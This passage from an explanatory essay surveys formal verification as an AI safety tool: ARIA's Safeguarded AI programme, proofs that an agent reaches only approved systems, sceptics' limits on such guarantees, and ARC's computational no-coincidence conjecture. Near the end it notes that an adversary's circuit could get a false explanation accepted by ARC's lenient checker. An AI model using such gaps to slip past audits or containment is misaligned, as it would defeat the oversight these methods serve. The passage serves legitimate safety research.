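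Dalrymple started the best-known programme of this kind, with £59 million, at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on a mathematics blog, stresses that the project is about specifying jobs for an AI and verifying that it did them correctly, not building one. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses more narrowly on mathematical tools and cybersecurity in response to the rapid advance of AI, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, describes tools with which fleets of AI agents could produce formally verified products quickly and on a large scale. As evidence of what such agents can do, ARIA cites Claude Opus 4.6's rewrite of a 16,000-line software toolkit, which it completed on its own and which was estimated at 2 to 17 weeks of human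 work.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar strategy for the software around an AI system. Verification could show that an agent can reach only approved systems, or that access controls work as intended. The report predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs much easier to produce. It also says that verification can secure substantial parts of a vulnerable system but can't eliminate all risks.

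This seems to be the most promising use of proofs at present, because people can write ordinary software with verification in mind. But proving that an agent can't leave its approved systems doesn't establish what it will do inside them.

Sceptics doubt the model of the world more than the proofs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) accepts that formal methods give certainty for every case within a model, but points out that the guarantee is only as good as the model. A proof that a controller keeps a vehicle on the road may assume a certain tyre grip, and ice can make that assumption false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) falls between the two camps. It treats formal verification as a possible foundation for safe systems, but says that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier models. This limitation is hard to dispute,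 because verifiers run out of time even on small image classifiers.

ARC, where the game about triggers originated, is looking for something weaker than a proof. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns reversible circuits that map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. A circuit is special if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so we expect about $2^n$ of them to do so. With $n=10$, we expect 1,024, and the chance of having none is about $10^{-445}$. If a circuit is special, its structure presumably explains why.

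Under the conjecture, this reason always fits into a short text. More exactly, some fast checker accepts every special circuit when given a suitable text of polynomial length, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever text it is given. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks, without taking a position on whether it is true. The paper finds, by an approximate calculation, that very wide random networks behave like random functions exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. The ReLU averages about 0.4, so it would have to be shifted down to meet this condition.

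An ordinary proof checker must reject every circuit that isn't special. ARC's checker may accept some of these circuits as long as it rarely accepts random ones, which is why the conjecture could be true even if NP and coNP differ. This leniency also limits the checker's use for auditing, because an adversary's circuit isn't random and the checker might accept a false explanation of it. A worst-case audit would need another way to rule that out.
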